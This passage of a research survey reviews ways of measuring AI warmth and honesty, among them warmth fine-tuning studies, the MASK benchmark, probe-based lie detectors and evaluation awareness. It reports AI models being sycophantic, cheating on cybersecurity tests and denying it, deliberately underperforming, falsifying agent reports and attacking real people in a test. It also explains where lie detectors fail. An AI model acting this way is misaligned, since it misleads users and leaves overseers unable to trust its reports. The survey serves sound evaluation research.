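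In the same study, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may both reflect an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people only partly share. The evidence for this is weak because the study had only 25 models, but it is a reason not to validate a warmth judge against another model's answers.

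### When warmth becomes the goal

A flawed score does more damage when developers train a model to raise it. Suppose a judge's empathy score is the average of how tender a reply sounds and how well it shows understanding, and a chatbot starts at 3 out of 5 on both. Tender phrases are easy to add, so training raises tenderness to 5, but the phrases crowd out specific details and understanding falls to 2.5. The score rises from 3 to 3.75 even though the chatbot now shows less understanding, which is harder to fake than tenderness.

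Ratings from real users don't prevent this. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply when they read it, and people often like being told they are right.

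Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training for warmth alone could make models less accurate. They had a model rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

The warm versions gave more wrong answers on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false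 belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other. To test whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, they also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

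Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion because the warm model wasn't compared with one trained on the same conversations with the replies unaltered. They made this comparison using 15,870 conversations and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that training on the unaltered replies often reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, or more. On maths problems, for example, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 82% to 55% with the unaltered replies and to 59% with the warm ones. They attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

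Their results on the four question sets closest to Ibrahim and colleagues' support this. Across three models, the warm version did worse than the unaltered one in only four of 12 comparisons. Unaltered replies are also a cleaner control than cold ones, since rewriting a reply to be brief and direct might itself protect accuracy.

But Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, both of which probably make it easier for fine-tuning to damage a model. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were much larger and mostly undamaged. Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. When they trained models on examples that better matched the tests, warm replies lowered scores on a measure of honesty by 9 to 23 points for all three models. Replies whose tone varied with the task, for example firm when correcting false beliefs and warm when giving emotional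 support, led to better scores on that measure every time.

Most likely, fine-tuning caused much of the damage in the small models, and uniform warmth does further harm, especially when users are sad or mistaken. To settle this, researchers would have to train large models on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same replies and test them with such users.

Developers can also train a model for empathy directly through reinforcement learning, in which each reply the model writes receives a numerical reward and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) based the reward on simulated users' emotion scores, which rose or fell during a conversation. A small Qwen model's score on a benchmark of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and it largely kept its ability in maths and coding. However, the benchmark also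 relies on simulated users, so the result shows that the model learned to please them, and real people might react differently.

Shi and colleagues trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, using a reward for empathy and additional terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. This was a single training run, so it is only weak evidence that the problem isn't limited to models trained to imitate warm examples.

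Reducing a model's sycophancy can make it worse at acknowledging users. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight recent models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic conversations fell from 64% to 7%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge users properly rose from 5.5% to 42%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, while failures to acknowledge users rose from 1% to 15.5%. A benchmark that scored only sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement in both models. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already handled badly, so these rates are higher than ordinary users would see.

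The trade-off is partly avoidable. With a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, Gemini was sycophantic in 25% of conversations and failed on validation in 1%. But Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted that prompt by hand to do well on their own rubric, so they don't treat the result as an independent test. They also ask developers not to use their judge to reward models in training, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules. A developer who trains on a warmth score needs a second measure that the training never uses, preferably ratings from people who know they are talking to a machine, along with some evidence of how those people fare afterwards.

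## Can one model grade another's honesty?

The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments gave more wrong answers, but a wrong answer isn't necessarily a dishonest one. A model is honest if what it asserts matches what it represents as true. If it learned a false date from its training data and repeats it, it is honest but inaccurate. Developers have sometimes treated honesty and accuracy as the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty tests as checking whether models gave accurate and factual information.

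A single "honesty" score can mix at least four qualities. Suppose users ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Quality | A reply that passes | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Canberra." | "Sydney." |
| Calibration | "Canberra, I'm 80% sure," from a model that is right about 80% of the time when it gives that figure | "Canberra, I'm 99% sure," from a model that is right 70% of the time when it gives that figure |
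| Match between assertion and belief | "Sydney," from a model that represents Sydney as the capital | "Sydney," from a model that represents Canberra as the capital |
| Honest-sounding tone | "I want to be upfront that I could be wrong, but I think it's Sydney." | "Canberra, obviously. Next question." |

Whether a reply is honest depends on a fact about the model that isn't in the transcript, so an LLM judge that reads only the transcript can't tell which of the two identical replies in the third row is honest. It can check accuracy against an atlas and recognise a candid tone from the words. Measuring calibration takes many answers whose correctness is known. A judge may overlook overconfidence in any one answer, since Chen and colleagues found that judges often miss edits that make a claim more confident. If asked to score honesty, a judge will probably rely on accuracy and tone, and a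 chatbot trained to raise that score could learn to write "to be completely honest" more often.

A judge has more evidence when a model talks about its own actions, because a log can show what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). A judge with the log can see that such a denial is false. It still has to assume that the model knew the truth, but that is safer to assume about a recent action than about an obscure fact from its training.

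### Comparing answers with and without pressure

For other statements, researchers need a separate way to find out what the model represents as true. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark does this by asking the model when it has no reason to lie. It contains 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private so that they can tell if developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example concerns one checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

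1. The model answers a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false. For example, the prompt might ask it to write a press statement for a politician who has boasted of ending poverty.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
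3. An LLM judge turns each answer into a value, such as "above 5%", "not above 5%" or "no clear answer". A program then compares the values.

The program records a lie if the model's statement under pressure differs from its belief. It separately compares the belief with the true answer to measure accuracy. The judge therefore never has to decide whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues considered asking the judge directly, but found this unreliable.

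*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts give the model a motive to misstate a well-known fact, and others give it private information and encourage it to tell the user something else. The rest ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains a false claim, or write disinformation.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The share of examples on which a model lied ranged, among the best-known ones, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The honesty score is

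honesty = 1 − P(lie),

which gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%. But none of these models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude must therefore have dodged the question, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27%. A model that refused to answer anything would score 100%.

The results include good evidence that the honesty score measures something other than accuracy, since the two did not rise together. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

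The negative figure doesn't show that larger models are less honest, because they also answer the neutral questions more consistently. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the small model has a consistent belief on 60% of the examples and the large one on 90%, they will lie on 30% and 45% of all examples, and the large model's rate will be higher only because it has more beliefs to contradict.

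More recent scores vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, uses a normalised honesty score that it describes as more conservative. Meta's model and most of the others compared scored around 45%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. These results suggest that language models don't inevitably lie under this kind of pressure. The report dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models released that autumn.

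Several checks support MASK. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o answered, they also asked it a question meant to take it out of its assigned role, and its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. Models that preferred honest outcomes in a separate set of choices, such as returning a lost wallet over falsifying a financial report, also tended to lie less (a correlation of about −0.5). This is convergent evidence, although a model that has learned to describe itself as honest might choose the honest outcomes without being honest elsewhere.

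There is less evidence that the score predicts behaviour in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be significant. Winning also takes skill, and bluffing in a game that calls for it isn't dishonest in the usual sense. The result is therefore weak evidence against MASK, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of how deceptive a model can be.

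### Is the elicited answer a belief?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure, if it also answers related questions consistently. They don't claim that models believe things as people do. They point to research in which a model that had learned the Eiffel Tower's location used that fact across many different prompts. This definition is enough for many purposes. If a chatbot tells neutral questioners that a product has a fault and tells customers that it doesn't, the customers have a good reason to complain, whether or not the chatbot believes things as people do.

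The comparison works only if the model's belief stays the same under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that prompts can change what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini that it wasn't. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, saying "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

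Smith and colleagues suspect that models are often acting when they respond to MASK's prompts. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and described its own steady voice before assuring the president that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as a lie, but novelists write such lines for their characters without lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues followed MASK prompts with a request to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always went back to describing itself as Google's model.

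Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that offer "new evidence" for a false claim. But most of the models Smith and colleagues asked judged MASK's prompts less plausible than real ones, and larger, newer models were generally the most sceptical. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have caused some of this scepticism, since a model might not consider whether a scenario is realistic until asked.

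MASK is reasonable evidence of how readily a model writes falsehoods on request, but much weaker evidence that the model intends to deceive the person it is talking to. Readiness to write falsehoods matters even if the model is playing a part, because a false press statement can still mislead its readers.

It can also be unclear whether a model has asserted anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector called Jev on MASK examples in which the model continues a user's draft. By the benchmark's labels, Jev wrongly flagged 13 of them as lies. In 11 of these, the model had continued a false draft, which was labeled as taking no position. One draft said that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. Jev counted the continuation as a false assertion, while the labels treated the model more like a ghostwriter. Either view is defensible, so some of Jev's apparent errors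 reflect a disagreement about what counts as lying.

A model's behaviour can also conflict with its answer to a neutral question. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It may have acted against what it believed, or it may have represented the situation differently while working on the task than while answering questions about it. In the second case, its neutral answer did not reflect the belief that guided its actions.

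A stronger test is whether a model uses the supposed belief in tasks that don't mention it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to assume that the user was a woman, or in other versions a man, but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one of these models replied that it had no information. But when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker. On new tasks of this kind, models built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden assumption 60% and 78% of the time, respectively. Because models can act on the assumption without stating it, this is better evidence of a belief than another answer to a direct question.

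### Lie detectors for language models

MASK needs a set of neutral questions for every fact it covers. A lie detector would be more useful if it could judge any statement without such preparation. Some detectors analyze what a model writes, and others analyze its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Detectors that use activations usually rely on a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from known lies and known truths.

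An early lie detector, described in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), looked very promising. After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple classifier predicted from the answers whether it had lied. They trained the classifier on GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies that arose in simulated sales conversations.

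Cooney and colleagues at AISI tested a version of this detector and three others on two kinds of lie. For the first, they asked 31 models trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, this time using one of 64 prompts that led the model to lie or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. For the second, they used 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately doing badly at maths.

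The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognised. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

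The figures for prompted lies come from the same Qwen models before the training, so a difference in ability can't explain the drop. To find the cause, the researchers gave untrained models the gender secret through a prompt. The first two detectors still did poorly, so they seem to have failed because this kind of lie was new to them. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the secret into the model had weakened the probe. Some classifiers trained on people's lies also do no better than chance on a different kind of lie.

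The fourth detector was an LLM judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But its task was much easier because Cooney and colleagues, who needed proof that the models were lying, had kept only conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They describe the problem as circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says already requires some kind of lie detector. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already detect.

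Some of the drop comes from the choice of cut-off, the score above which a detector labels a reply a lie. The Apollo probe still gave a random trained lie a higher score than a random honest reply 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the researchers had set its cut-off using ordinary chatbot replies, and that cut-off was badly placed for these models. A company would face the same problem, since it can't adjust the cut-off for lies it hasn't discovered yet.

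Published figures depend on such details. The developers of the Apollo probe reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also rebuilt the probe, which caught 86.7% of lies at the same false-alarm rate, and presented this result as confirmation of the original work.

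A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few lies when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts of AI agents that used software tools under pressure and sometimes falsified their results. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 reports are falsified and that these rates apply to whole reports. At the 2% setting, the probe would flag about 227 reports, of which about 28 would be falsified. At the 1% setting, it would flag about 109, of which about 9 would be falsified. The stricter setting would give reviewers fewer reports to check, but a slightly smaller share of those reports would be falsified.

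The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that a different model, Gemini, had produced. The probe therefore can't have had access to what Gemini represented as true. It detected something about how GLM represented the transcripts, so its output is closer to an observer's impression than to a measurement of Gemini's beliefs.

Probes can do far worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72, and detected between 2% and 8% of the deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

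Models that judge honesty from text do very well when they are given context that the statement itself lacks. *Just Ask Jev* reports AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on three parts of MASK when Jev could compare a statement with the model's answers to five neutral questions. Telling Jev what the model believed hardly improved these scores. The model under test was Gemma-2-2B, which is small and fairly old, and its lies may have been easy to spot. On another benchmark, showing Jev the goal of the deception raised its AUROC from 0.926 to 0.976, because an evasive answer looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know what it is meant to hide.

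Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still contribute to an audit alongside other methods. Their results also give some grounds for optimism, since all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown that this also holds for lies that come from training, and the researchers did not test models trained to evade the detectors.

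### Counting guesses

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a much narrower measure that avoids the question of belief. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and looks at the ones a model fails to answer correctly. The firm calls the result a "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of ignorance)

The rate matters to users who want a model to indicate when it lacks an answer, and anyone with the questions and correct answers can check it.

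A lower guessing rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 80 right and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers, while one that gets 30 right and guesses on 20% of the rest gives 14.

The measure also covers only one part of honesty. A model that gives a wrong answer may internally represent it as true, which would make it mistaken rather than dishonest. And a model that claims not to know things it does know would have a guessing rate of zero. One of Cooney and colleagues' trained models deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. If it did so by answering "I don't know", it would get a perfect score on this measure while lying every time.

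### Models that suspect a test

These tests all assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic found in its own investigations that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

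Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is tested in 1,000 conversations and suspects a test in 960 of them. It lies in 5% of those 960 and in 30% of the other 40, which makes 48 + 12 = 60 lies, or 6% overall. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use and lies there at the same 30% rate, it will lie five times as often as it did in the test overall. Researchers could analyze the 40 conversations separately, but such a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. Those conversations may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or giving the model less reason to lie.

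Suspicion could also push the score in the other direction. A model that takes MASK's scenarios for fiction may lie more freely in them than it would to a real customer. If a model is aware of being tested, there is therefore reason to distrust its score, but the score could be either too high or too low.

The published results on Mythos 5.2 leave that open too, as cheema points out. Anthropic reported signs in Mythos 5.2's internal states that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But it gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and a model could do that while recognising every test. The change in behaviour is what matters for an honesty score, and the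 43% comes from another model's judgment of whether there was one.

Researchers could measure the change with pairs of conversations that differ only in how much they look like a test. This is the same idea as a construct-preserving edit, since removing the signs of a test shouldn't affect whether a model tells the truth. Finding all the signs is hard, because a capable model may notice some that the researchers missed.

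A model's belief that it is being tested does little to excuse its behaviour in the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, although the people in the original incident were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised the test.

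Developers can check some statements without staging a scenario. When an agent reports that it ran all the tests or didn't touch a file, they can compare the report with the log of its ordinary work. This check wouldn't detect lies about other subjects, but the agent would have no artificial scenario to recognise.
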